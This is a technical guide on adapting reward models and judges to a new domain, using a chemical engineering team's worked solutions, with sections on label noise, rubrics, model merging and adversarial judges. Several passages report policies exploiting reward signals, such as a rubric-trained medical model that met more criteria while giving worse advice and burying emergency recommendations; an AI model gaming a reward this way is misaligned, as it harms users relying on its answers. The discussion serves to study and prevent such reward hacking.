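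Finally, a reference can make judging much worse on open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) had judges look for errors in news summaries. Showing the judge the original article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. With only the reference summary, the judge did no better than with neither document. Even a good summary leaves things out, so the judge presumably objected to true statements that were missing from the reference. When judging answers about why a column floods, the team would do better to show the judge the column's operating data than one engineer's explanation.

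For open-ended tasks, MiniMax uses a reference answer as a standard to beat. Several models answer each prompt, and the reward model picks the reference from their answers in a tournament. During training, the judge gives the policy's answer −1 if it is worse than the reference, 0 if it is similar and 1 if it is better, so an answer can get the top score without resembling the reference. However, MiniMax's engineers found that their generative judges preferred longer answers regardless of the quality of the reasoning, and that trying to correct this bias before training often didn't work. They therefore monitored the length of the policy's answers throughout training and adjusted the judge whenever the answers grew longer without getting better.

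## Retraining a reward model from problems with known solutions

A reward model that ranks answers to new problems has to work without a reference solution. The chemical engineering team can still use its worked solutions to label the policy's answers for training, as long as it leaves the solutions out of the reward model's input.

### Sampling and labelling

The team first sets aside 200 problems for testing, which leaves 1,800 for training. All answers to a given problem should go into the same set. If ten answers to the vessel problem went into the training set and six into the test set, the model could learn that answers ending in 1.09 bar are correct and pass the test without checking any reasoning.

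Textbooks also contain near-copies of problems with different numbers, and these belong on the same side of the split. *AceMath* removed a training problem if it shared 13 consecutive words with a test question and the longest sequence of words common to both exceeded 60% of its length. Changed numbers break up these matches, so the engineering team should replace every number with a placeholder before comparing problems.

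Next, the policy writes 16 answers to each of the 1,800 problems (28,800 in total). The answers need to vary, because the reward model learns little more from 16 copies of one solution than from a single copy. *Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving* (Jie, Luong and colleagues, 2023) sampled 100 answers per problem from an early version of its policy, saved after the second pass through the training data. Early versions give more diverse solutions. *AceMath* took four answers from each of 14 language models, then added 30,000 problems answered by the models whose work the reward model would later score.

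The engineering team should probably take most answers from its own policy, since Aggarwal and colleagues found that judges trained on other models' answers were less useful. Adding a few answers from other models would make the reward model less dependent on one style, as long as each model contributes both correct and incorrect answers.

The checker then labels the answers. Jie and colleagues accepted a number if it was within 0.001 of the known answer, which suits school mathematics but not quantities with units. An unrounded answer of 1.08996 bar would match a reference of 1.09 bar, but the same pressure in kilopascals, 108.996, would fail against 109. A relative tolerance, such as 1%, would accept both.

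Both studies drop problems whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, because those give the model no correct and incorrect answers to compare. *AceMath* then keeps six answers per problem, split as evenly as possible between correct and incorrect. Balancing within each problem is better than balancing only across the whole collection, because it stops a model trained with cross-entropy from scoring the problem's difficulty instead of the answer. For a reactor problem with four correct and twelve incorrect answers, the team would keep four of each.

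*AceMath* had about 2.1 million answers to 356,000 problems to train on. Its 72-billion-parameter reward model chose among eight answers to each test problem and got 69.5% right on average over seven mathematics tests, compared with 65.0% for majority voting. A perfect selector would have reached 77.2%, so the reward model closed a little over a third of the gap between majority voting and perfect selection. The reference answers came from GPT-4o-mini, so the method can evidently work with imperfect references.

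### How wrong labels affect training

Suppose 40% of the policy's 28,800 answers are correct. The checker rejects 10% of the correct answers, perhaps because of their units or rounding, and accepts 2% of the wrong ones:

| | Labelled correct | Labelled incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually correct | 10,368 | 1,152 | 11,520 |
| Actually wrong | 346 | 16,934 | 17,280 |
| Total | 10,714 | 18,086 | 28,800 |
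| Share of labels that are wrong | 3.2% | 6.4% | 5.2% |

If the team pairs answers at random across the two label groups, about 91% of the pairs rank a correct answer above a wrong one. Another 6% compare two correct answers, 3% compare two wrong ones, and only 0.2% rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Random errors like these mostly slow training, because they don't push the scores in a consistent direction.

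They do change what a cross-entropy score means. Even a perfect model would learn to give correct answers a probability of 0.90 and wrong ones 0.02, since those are the rates at which the checker accepts them. In general, an answer with a true probability $p$ of being correct gets

$$0.02 + 0.88\,p,$$

so a cutoff of 0.80 only admits answers with a true probability of at least 0.89. Balancing the classes shifts the scores as well. If the team discards incorrect answers at random until the two groups are equal, it should subtract $\ln(18{,}086/10{,}714)$, or about 0.52, from each raw score before converting it to a probability.

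The errors matter more than the averages suggest because they are concentrated in the easiest and hardest problems. If the policy solves a problem in 15 of 16 attempts, the checker will reject an average of 1.5 correct answers and about one wrong one, so most of the answers labelled incorrect are correct. If all 16 attempts are correct, there is an 81% chance that the checker rejects at least one, so the filter will usually keep a problem it should have dropped. If all 16 are wrong, there is a 28% chance that the checker accepts at least one, and then every answer labelled correct is wrong.

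A simple remedy is to keep only problems that have at least three answers with each label, which lowers the two chances from 81% to 21% and from 28% to 0.4%. But this also removes hard problems that the policy solved only once or twice, which are valuable for training. A better remedy is to send the minority answers on such problems to a reference-based judge, or to an engineer if there are only a few.

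These calculations assume that the checker's errors are independent, but a checker tends to repeat its mistakes. If it can't convert psi, it will reject every correct answer in psi, and the reward model can learn to score answers in psi as incorrect. More data won't fix this, because the extra labels contain the same mistake. Before training, the team should look at a sample of rejected answers from each topic, unit and answer format, and repair the checker if they find a pattern of mistakes.

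*AceMath* deals with false rejections by using an existing reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, to rank the labelled answers. For each problem, it samples from the 14 highest-scoring correct answers and the 14 lowest-scoring incorrect ones. A correct answer mislabelled as incorrect will probably score high, so this selection tends to exclude it. The method slightly raised a 7-billion-parameter reward model's average, from 67.07 to 67.41.

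Selecting the lowest-scoring incorrect answers could do harm in chemical engineering. The team's mathematics reward model may give high scores to answers that treat Celsius as an absolute scale, because their algebra is correct. The selection would then remove mistakes that the model needs to learn from. The team would do better to check labels with a judge that can see the worked solution.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

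A checker that compares only final results accepts a correct number from a faulty solution. Suppose a feed contains equal masses of benzene and toluene, and the policy uses the toluene mass fraction in place of the benzene mass fraction. Both are 0.5, so the result is right. Training on this solution as a correct example teaches the reward model to reward a method that fails for any other mixture.

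A policy is more likely to be right by luck on multiple-choice questions. If it guesses among ten options, it will get 1.6 out of 16 attempts right on average. Asking for the numerical result without the options removes most of these lucky answers.

The problem is more common in some datasets than in others. The 15% of benchmark solutions with a wrong step but a correct result include some that later corrected the mistake. Lee and colleagues tested whether models trained on final-answer labels use the reasoning by replacing every step but the last with steps from other solutions. Accuracy fell significantly for both value-head and generative models, and it fell more for 7-billion-parameter models than for smaller ones. The models were evidently using more than the final answer, though unrelated steps are much easier to detect than a swapped mass fraction.

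One way to find faulty solutions is to label their steps. Zeng and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter language model the question, the correct answer and a solution divided into numbered steps. The model returned the number of the first bad step, or −1 if there was none. The engineering team could do the same for solutions that reach the right result, and include the full reference solution in the prompt. The labeling should allow for valid alternative methods, since a solution using moles can be correct even if the reference uses masses.

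If the judge finds a mistake that the solution never corrects, it is usually safest to drop the answer, because labelling it incorrect relies on the judge being right about the step, and labelling it correct rewards the bad reasoning. For problems simple enough to turn into code, the team can change the inputs, for example from 50% benzene to 40%, and check whether the same method still gives the right result.

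### Training the two forms

A value head can be trained on single answers labelled correct or incorrect, or on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. *AceMath* reports that pairs worked better for its largest model, with an average score of 69.5, compared with 68.7 for cross-entropy on single answers.

Starting from a language model already trained in the subject also helped slightly. The 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 67.4 when built from *AceMath*'s own mathematics model and 66.9 when built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Model size mattered more on difficult material. On tests requiring college-level knowledge, extra training data barely helped models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, while models with 14 or 32 billion kept improving. Chemical engineering is probably closer to those tests than to school mathematics, so a very small value-head model may learn little from the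 28,800 answers.

The single-subject sets on which Lee and colleagues' value heads did badly were small. The engineering set had 500 questions and 6,032 answers, and the chemistry set had 500 questions and 6,537 answers, compared with 5,750 questions and 84,098 answers for all 14 subjects together. The engineering team has more answers than any one of those subjects, but its 1,800 problems are still a narrow set for training a value head.

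Lee and colleagues used LoRA, a method that leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. The value heads performed about 2% worse when trained with the same LoRA settings as the generative models, so a team comparing the two forms should tune each separately.

Training a generative reward model requires a rationale for each answer as well as a label. Lee and colleagues used QwQ-32B to write four rationales per answer, then removed any that were too long, had no readable verdict or had a verdict that didn't match the label. They also balanced the Yes and No examples. About 51% of the rationales remained. At four per answer, the engineering team would generate 115,200 rationales and might keep roughly half. The prompt for the model that writes them should include the worked solution, as in Zhang and colleagues' method.

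Filtering by verdict also removes many labelling errors. Suppose the rationale writer reaches the right verdict 95% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the checker's. It will then agree with only 5% of the wrong labels, and the share of wrong labels among the "incorrect" examples will fall from 6.4% to about 0.4%. But if the writer, like the checker, fails to convert psi, its rationales will support the checker's mistakes. A team training a value head can remove the same errors by discarding answers on which the checker and the writer disagree.

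This may be one reason why generative models are less sensitive to noisy labels. In a mathematics experiment, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some step labels and found that this hurt value heads more. It is unclear which value head was sensitive, because the paper identifies it as the outcome model in the introduction but as the process model in the analysis.

The team could instead skip the written rationales and use reinforcement learning on the labels alone, as Wu and colleagues did for one version of their slow mode. This method has no separate filter for bad labels, so when the checker wrongly rejects a correct answer, training rewards the model for rejecting it too.

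### Why not prefer the worked solution?

The policy's answers need labelling because some of them may be correct. The team could skip this step by marking the worked solution to each problem as preferred and every policy answer as rejected, which would give 28,800 preference pairs without a checker. But if 40% of the policy's answers are correct, 11,520 of those pairs would compare one correct answer with another.

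An even bigger problem is that every preferred answer comes from a textbook and every rejected one from a language model. As with pairs from a strong and a weak model, the reward model can tell the two apart by style alone. In use, all the candidates come from the policy, so the reward model would pick the one that sounds most like a textbook, even if it ends in 2.00 bar.

*AceMath* reports two tests that suggest how strong this effect can be. Both use the same 500 math problems. In RewardBench's version, the reward model chooses between a human-written correct solution and one incorrect solution by GPT-4. In RewardMATH, it chooses between GPT-4's rewrite of the correct solution and nine incorrect solutions by various models. Guessing would score 50% on the first test and 10% on the second.

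The second test is harder partly because there are more wrong answers to beat. If a model beats one wrong answer with probability $q$, and each comparison is independent, it beats all nine with probability $q^9$. The last column gives this estimate:

| Reward model | Human-written, one rival | Rewritten, nine rivals | Estimate for nine rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7 | 20.5 | 88.9 |
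| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 22.2 | 75.1 |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 94.9 | 37.3 | 62.4 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 92.6 | 57.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1 | 68.9 | 76.7 |

The three general reward models at the top fall far below the estimate, while the three mathematics models stay fairly close to it. *AceMath* attributes the difference partly to style, since human-written solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed. The incorrect solutions in the second test may also be harder to recognise, so style probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Whatever the cause, a score of 98.7% on the first test was a poor guide to whether a model could find the correct solution among answers written by language models.

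The shortcut can work if the team removes the difference in authorship. One language model could rewrite both the worked solution and an incorrect attempt in the same style, and the checker could then confirm that neither result has changed. The team could instead insert a realistic error into a copy of the worked solution, such as leaving the temperatures in Celsius, and carry it through to the result, so that both answers have nearly the same wording. The inserted errors need to resemble the policy's own mistakes, or the reward model will learn to detect only artificial ones.

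Rewriting is most useful for problems that the policy never solves. All sixteen of the policy's answers to such a problem are incorrect, so the rewritten solution can serve as the correct one. Mixing a small number of these examples with ordinary pairs makes the reward model less likely to rely on style.

Preferring the original solution can also make sense when its style is part of what the team wants, as with explanations written by an experienced engineer. This is less risky if the judge keeps training against a policy that is learning to imitate those solutions, because training then gradually removes the obvious differences between the policy's solutions and the originals.

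### Keeping what the model already knows

Retraining a reward model on chemical engineering can make it worse at mathematics, a problem called forgetting. This matters even if the team no longer needs to judge mathematics problems, because the model must still detect algebra errors, such as a dropped minus sign in a mass balance.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) found that fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 preference pairs that favoured harmful answers in one domain reversed its preferences in seven others. The same data had a less complete effect on the underlying language model. The engineering team has no reason to expect a reversal, because its data is not harmful. However, the study also found that narrow fine-tuning brought the internal representations of good and harmful answers closer together whatever the training data contained. A reward model could therefore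 still rank old examples correctly while the gaps between their scores shrink, which would make it more vulnerable to noise.

The usual precaution is to mix examples from the old domain into the training data. Removing the MATH-based examples from DeepSeek-GRM's training data lowered its accuracy on several kinds of question, and the single-subject results from Lee and colleagues also support a broad mix, at least for value heads. None of these studies establishes the right proportion for a mathematics model moving to engineering. The team could start with equal numbers of mathematics and engineering answers, then try a smaller share of mathematics, and compare the results on held-out problems from both domains.

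If the original training data isn't available, the team can make a substitute by sampling answers to public mathematics problems and labeling them the same way as the engineering answers. It should sample both sets from the same policy, because otherwise the reward model could associate each subject with a different writing style.

Forgetting may also depend on who wrote the training text. *RAFT* (2026), which studies language models that generate answers rather than score them, argues that fitting text far from a model's natural style causes abrupt changes that overwrite earlier knowledge. It therefore has the model rewrite the known solutions in its own style, then filters the rewrites by meaning. This is a reason to let a generative reward model write its own rationales where it can, given the worked solution, instead of training it on those of a very different model.

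LoRA is a simpler solution if the team knows which domain each problem belongs to. It leaves the original network unchanged, so the team can switch on the additional weights for engineering problems and switch them off for mathematics, which keeps the mathematics scores exactly as they were. The model may still become worse at checking the algebra in engineering problems, so the training data should include some mathematics anyway.

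### Merging models

Another approach adds knowledge of a subject without any preference data. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, combined a general value-head reward model with a language model fine-tuned to solve problems in a particular domain. Both came from the same pretrained model, Llama-2-7B, so each weight in one had a counterpart in the other. They averaged the weights,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{domain}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reward}},$$

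with $\lambda = 0.35$ in the main experiments, and kept the value head from the reward model. For tokens that only one model's vocabulary contained, they copied the weights from that model.

The first five columns of the table show accuracy on parts of RewardBench. The last shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved by picking the best of 16 answers:

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Code | Mathematics | GSM8K |
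|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 78.9 | 68.2 | 35.3 |
| Fine-tuned on a small mathematics set | 94.7 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 79.1 | 68.7 | 35.2 |
| Merged with MetaMath-7B | 95.8 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 85.7 | 79.6 | 40.7 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH-7B | 96.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 40.5 |
| Merged with a code model | 96.1 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 84.3 | 71.8 | – |

Merging with a mathematics model raised accuracy on mathematics by 11 to 17 points and the share of GSM8K problems solved by about five points. Lin and colleagues report no significant loss elsewhere, but accuracy on hard chat questions fell by about three points with either mathematics model. The original model was below chance on those questions, so the drop is weak evidence of how merging would affect a model that does well on chat.

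The method also worked with a Mistral reward model, whose accuracy on mathematics rose from 55.0 to 85.0 while its accuracy on code fell from 93.5 to 92.6. Accuracy in choosing answers on GSM8K rose much less, from 44.2% to 46.6%. Merging with the code model did not improve results on a programming test, where even a perfect selector could have added little.

These results don't show that merging beats retraining. The fine-tuned model in the table learned from a very small set, and the steps between the accuracies reported for that set suggest it had only about 32 mathematics pairs. An engineering team with 28,800 labelled answers has far more data. The experiments also date from 2024 and use reward models that are weak by current standards, so a strong model may gain less.

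Merging also requires a chemical engineering model with the same architecture and ancestor as the team's reward model. If none exists, the team can fine-tune a copy of the reward model's ancestor on the 1,800 worked solutions. Xiang and colleagues got poor results when they fine-tuned a policy on worked solutions and then continued with reinforcement learning, but a partial merge may limit the damage.

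Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on four reasoning models in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*. They fine-tuned each model on human-written solutions, which contain no long reasoning, then merged the result with the original in the proportion that restored the model's reasoning behaviour on the new task. This improved performance on coding and summarisation by up to 11.0%, reduced performance on other tasks by 0.7% on average, and cost less than $10 per model. These models produce answers instead of judging them, so the result is most relevant to a generative reward model that reasons before giving its verdict.

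*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) compared model merging with training on mixed data as ways to combine skills that policies had learned through reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Merging took almost no extra compute when specialist models already existed. Training on mixed data did not require specialist models, but the result depended on how much data came from each domain. Neither approach caused a measurable loss on held-out abilities.

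If a suitable specialist model is available, the engineering team could try merging first, since it takes little compute. Lin and colleagues suggest a $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.5, because larger values made the reward model worse. The team could use half of its 200 held-out problems to choose $\lambda$ and keep the other half for the final test. It also needs to reset any score cutoff, because merging changed the gap between the scores of good and bad answers even when accuracy improved. It can then retrain the merged model on its labelled answers and keep the merge only if the result does better than the original model retrained on those answers.

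## Writing criteria for a new domain from its ground-truth solutions

A generative reward model follows instructions in its prompt, so a team can adapt it to a new domain by adding a rubric to the prompt, without changing its weights. A rubric is a written list of criteria or known errors that the model checks an answer against. The chemical engineering team can use its worked solutions to list the errors in the policy's wrong answers. This list applies to the whole domain, including problems with no known solution. The team can also turn each worked solution into criteria for that problem alone.

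### From wrong answers to a list of errors

In the Amazon study *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026), Weir, Sanders and colleagues built error lists for chemical engineering, mathematics and programming. They started from reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and kept those that ended in a wrong answer.

A trace often contains dead ends that the model later abandons, so a language model first compresses it to the steps that affect the final answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 then receives the problem, the compressed trace and the correct solution, and identifies what probably caused the wrong answer. It writes each error as a rubric item with a keyword, a description of fewer than 25 words, and details that help a judge verify the error. Finally, a model groups related keywords, which roughly halves their number.

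For the answer of 2.00 bar to the vessel problem, an item in this format might be:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Keyword | Gas laws |
| Error | Uses Celsius temperatures in a gas-law ratio, which gives a wrong pressure or volume. |
| How to verify | The trace divides one Celsius temperature by another, or treats a doubled Celsius reading as a doubled temperature. |

The judge checks a new trace in two passes. In the keyword pass, it reads the compressed trace and the full list of keywords, and picks every keyword that might be relevant. In the item pass, it reads only the items under those keywords and decides which apply. If any item applies, the trace counts as incorrect.

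Suppose a new problem asks for the volume of a gas heated from 20 °C to 40 °C at constant pressure. The judge picks "Gas laws" and, without a solution to the new problem, can use the item to catch an answer that doubles the volume, even though the item came from a problem about pressure.

### Errors caught and correct answers rejected

For each domain, the researchers sampled 450 to 800 problems and used 80% of them to build a rubric of about 250 items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 then judged the remaining traces with and without the rubric. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong traces rejected and the share of correct traces accepted, rose by 11.6 points in programming, 4.8 in mathematics and 3.3 in chemical engineering. These are the counts implied by the published rates:

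| Domain | Judge | Wrong traces rejected | Correct traces accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical engineering | Plain | 80 of 103 | 32 of 55 |
| Chemical engineering | With rubric | 85 of 103 | 33 of 55 |
| Mathematics | Plain | 5 of 31 | 85 of 93 |
| Mathematics | With rubric | 19 of 31 | 52 of 93 |
| Programming | Plain | 5 of 41 | 32 of 32 |
| Programming | With rubric | 26 of 41 | 23 of 32 |

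The gain in chemical engineering comes from six traces, so it is weak evidence. In mathematics, the judge caught 14 more wrong traces with the rubric but rejected 33 more correct ones, so its correct verdicts fell from 90 to 71. The results also depend on the model. When Qwen3-235B both wrote and applied the rubrics, balanced accuracy rose from 60.0% to 67.4% in chemical engineering but fell from 63.4% to 53.6% in programming.

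Weir and colleagues also tested shorter versions of the rubric. For chemical engineering, the counts are:

| Rubric items | Wrong traces rejected, of 103 | Correct traces accepted, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain judge) | 80 | 32 |
| 25 | 27 | 48 |
| 50 | 41 | 41 |
| 100 | 68 | 36 |
| 150 | 81 | 29 |
| 296 | 85 | 33 |

With a 25-item rubric, the judge caught only a third as many wrong traces as it did with no rubric. It probably checked only for the listed errors and missed others. The team could try adding a general item, such as "contains any other error that changes the result", or combining the judge's verdict with that of a judge given no rubric.

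Longer lists catch more errors but create more chances for false alarms, just as longer solutions give a process model more steps to reject wrongly. With 50 independent items and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, the judge accepts only 61% of correct traces. In chemical engineering, asking the judge to confirm the items it had matched raised the number of correct traces accepted from 33 to 45, but reduced the number of wrong traces rejected from 85 to 51.

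The judge also misses errors that are already on the list. In chemical engineering, it rejected 66% of the wrong traces used to build the rubrics, and in the other two domains it rejected about 43%. Adding more items wouldn't fix this. The team should check whether the keyword pass fails to select the right items or the judge receives them but still misses the error.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 dates from 2024, and a current model may catch many of these errors without a list. Even with the older judge, the rubric did not improve balanced accuracy on philosophy and psychology questions. The team should write items only for the errors that a judge misses without a rubric.

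### Training a policy with the error list

Weir and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning with DAPO, a method related to GRPO. Amazon Nova Lite was the judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 wrote the rubric from 200 of the policy's wrong answers. On 340 mathematics problems, the policy solved 5.5% before training, 10.5% after training with the judge alone, and 15.2% after training with the judge and rubric. Training it with rewards for matching the known answers gave 16.1%.

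The rubric's lead over the plain judge is 45% in relative terms, or about 16 problems. The gap between the rubric and the known answers is only about three problems. Each score is the best from checks made every ten steps on the same 340 problems, so all are probably somewhat inflated.

The paper reports that the rubric method used less than 20% as many gold labels (known answers) as training with verifiable rewards. This compares the 200 wrong answers with the 1,400 problems used for reinforcement learning. It leaves out the 1,600 other problems with solutions that the researchers first used to fine-tune every version of the policy. Including those, the rubric method used about 1,800 known solutions, about 60% of the 3,000 used in training with verifiable rewards.

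The policy also learned to write much shorter responses. Penalizing very short ones raised the rubric method's best score by another 4.7 points, to 19.9%, above the score with known answers. However, the researchers didn't report a run that combined known answers with the same penalty.

In programming, the rubric-trained policy solved 2 of 80 test problems and the policy trained with the plain judge solved none. The study didn't compare these results with verifiable rewards because running the unit tests during training would have taken too many resources. It also didn't train a policy on chemical engineering.

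### Criteria for one problem at a time

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave a language model each problem and its reference answer, and had it write 7 to 20 criteria for that problem. It labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. A judge then checks the policy's answer against each criterion, and the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

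where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_j$ are 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. In another version, the judge reads all the criteria and gives a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall.

One chemistry question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene. The reference answer is a single sentence naming ethanol, but the rubric has seven criteria, including giving the right solvent, explaining the difference in polarity and not treating boric acid as an ionic compound. Most of what the criteria cover must have come from the rubric writer's own knowledge, so having a reference answer doesn't guarantee that the criteria are right. The engineering team's worked solutions give a rubric writer much more to use.

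To compare sources of criteria, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 health questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested it on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations scored against physicians' criteria. The policy scored 35.9% with criteria written from reference answers, 34.8% with criteria written by people, and 32.0% with criteria written without references. It scored 31.7% when the judge saw the reference answer itself. Removing the Pitfall criteria made no difference in a separate test. They suggest that a model has trouble predicting which errors a policy will make, which is a good reason to extract errors from actual wrong answers, as the Amazon study does.

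*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to problems without a reference answer. The policy writes eight answers, and a frozen copy of the original policy combines them into a new answer that serves as the reference. The same frozen copy turns this reference into at least five yes/no criteria, and GPT-4o checks each of the eight answers against them. An answer's reward is the share of criteria it meets.

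The table shows HealthBench scores on a scale from 0 to 1. In the third column, GPT-4o decided directly whether an answer was equivalent to the combined one:

| Policy | Before training | Direct comparison | Generated criteria | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

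The direct comparison is a weak baseline because two good pieces of health advice are rarely equivalent. The judge may therefore reject all eight answers, which gives GRPO no training signal. The combined reference did help, since Llama scored only 0.34 with criteria written from the question alone.

This method would suit the engineering team's open-ended questions better than its calculations. If all eight answers to the vessel problem use Celsius temperatures, the combined answer will probably be 2.00 bar too, and the criteria will reward the mistake. In mathematics, combining eight wrong answers produced a correct one on only about 1% of questions. The team already has worked solutions to its 2,000 problems and should use those where it can.

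### When meeting more criteria makes answers worse

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for a serious error by meeting easier criteria. In the boric acid example, an answer that names the wrong solvent but meets the other six criteria would still get a reward of 0.81.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. The model's HealthBench score, which measures how many question-specific criteria it met, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, such as clearly recommending emergency care. Its answers also became four times as long, and on one question the advice to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters.

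Shortening the answers by 42% brought almost no improvement, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Grouping the same criteria and awarding a group's points only to answers that met every criterion in it recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. The policy trained this way scored 35.0 on the question-specific criteria and 36.8 on the physicians' separate criteria, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

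These results make the HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards* and *Compute as Teacher* less convincing, because both studies measured success by the kind of score that rose here while the answers got worse. Each study also used the same judge model for training and testing. However, *Compute as Teacher* penalised answers longer than 750 tokens, which may have limited the problem.

The engineering team can group the criteria that a correct answer must meet. In the boric acid rubric, putting the Essential and Important criteria in one group would lower the reward for naming the wrong solvent from 0.81 to 0.23. The Amazon error list is even stricter, because one serious error cancels the whole reward. The reward is also lost if the judge wrongly reports a serious error, so this rule needs a more accurate judge than a weighted sum does.

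### Testing and correcting the criteria

An engineer can read a rubric and delete a bad item without retraining the reward model. Some errors are also easy to find automatically. The prompt in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) requires the rubric writer to confirm that the reference answer meets every essential criterion. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tests whether criteria favour the preferred answer in labelled pairs. The team can run the same test on pairs of correct and incorrect attempts.

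Criteria that pass these tests can still be too narrow. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of generated clothing images, notes that criteria based on one reference can penalise equally valid alternatives, and proposes counting errors instead. The team should test each rubric on correct attempts that use a different method from the worked solution, such as a balance done in mass units instead of moles.

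The team can give the judge general instructions for the domain instead of a list of errors. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 100 labelled cases per domain to write and select such instructions, which cover the order of checks and the principles to apply. The instructions raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, from 57.0% to 70.5%. When the same model wrote a new rubric for each question without a reference, its accuracy fell to 50.6%.

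The instructions did not always transfer between domains. In one case, using instructions from another domain lowered accuracy on factual questions by about 11 points, a relative drop of 21%. Weaker judges also had trouble following long instructions, and on health questions only the strongest judge gained significantly. Yue and colleagues attribute this partly to the amount of medical knowledge the task requires. An engineering rubric can supply some missing knowledge, such as the valid range of a heat-transfer correlation, but the judge still has to recognise when an answer goes outside that range.

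Training can help a judge use criteria better, but it changes the judge's weights. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the rubric writer and the judge. However, Yue and colleagues found that this judge scored 62.0% on RewardBench 2 without a rubric and 60.8% with one, so the team should always test the judge without a rubric as well.

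The policy will also make new errors as it improves. The team can extract these from new wrong answers to its 2,000 problems and add them to the list. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) warns that when criteria and policy change together, the criteria can drift and the two can reinforce each other's mistakes. Testing every new version of the criteria on the same labelled answers would help the team notice these problems.

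A value head can't use new criteria without retraining, just as it can't use a reference solution. To adapt it to the new domain, the team would have to label more answers with the rubric judge, check a sample of the labels against known solutions, and retrain the value head on the labeled answers.

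## Training a judge to tell ground-truth solutions from the policy's answers

Checkers, reference-based judges and rubrics all need a way to decide whether an answer is right, which the chemical engineering team may not have for its open-ended questions. Suppose the team has several thousand good explanations, written by experienced engineers, of why particular columns flooded. No software can mark the policy's attempts against these explanations, and a judge that compares the two may penalize an attempt for including anything the engineer left out.

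The team knows who wrote each answer, so it can train a judge to predict whether an answer comes from the engineers or from the policy. It then rewards the policy for answers that the judge attributes to the engineers. The judge and the policy both keep training. For example, once the policy's explanations are as short as the engineers', the judge can no longer use length to tell them apart and has to learn another difference. Researchers call this adversarial training.

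### The best possible judge

In each round, the policy answers a batch of problems, the judge scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge then trains with cross-entropy loss on the reference solutions to those problems and the policy's new answers, labeled "reference" and "policy" instead of "correct" and "incorrect".

Let $D(y)$ be the judge's estimated probability that answer $y$ to a given problem is a reference. If the judge trains on equal numbers of both kinds, the average loss from $y$ is proportional to

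$$-p_{\text{ref}}(y)\log D(y) - p_{\text{policy}}(y)\log\big(1-D(y)\big),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is how often the references give this answer and $p_{\text{policy}}(y)$ is how often the policy does. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best possible judge,

$$D(y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)+p_{\text{policy}}(y)}.$$

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) takes this formula from the 2014 work on generative adversarial networks, which introduced this kind of training.

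Suppose the reference answer to the vessel problem is always 1.09 bar. If the policy finds it 25% of the time, the correct answer scores 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A wrong answer never appears among the references, so it scores 0. The scores change as the policy improves:

| Policy's success rate | Score of 1.09 bar | Score of a wrong answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
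| 50% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | undefined | 0.50 |

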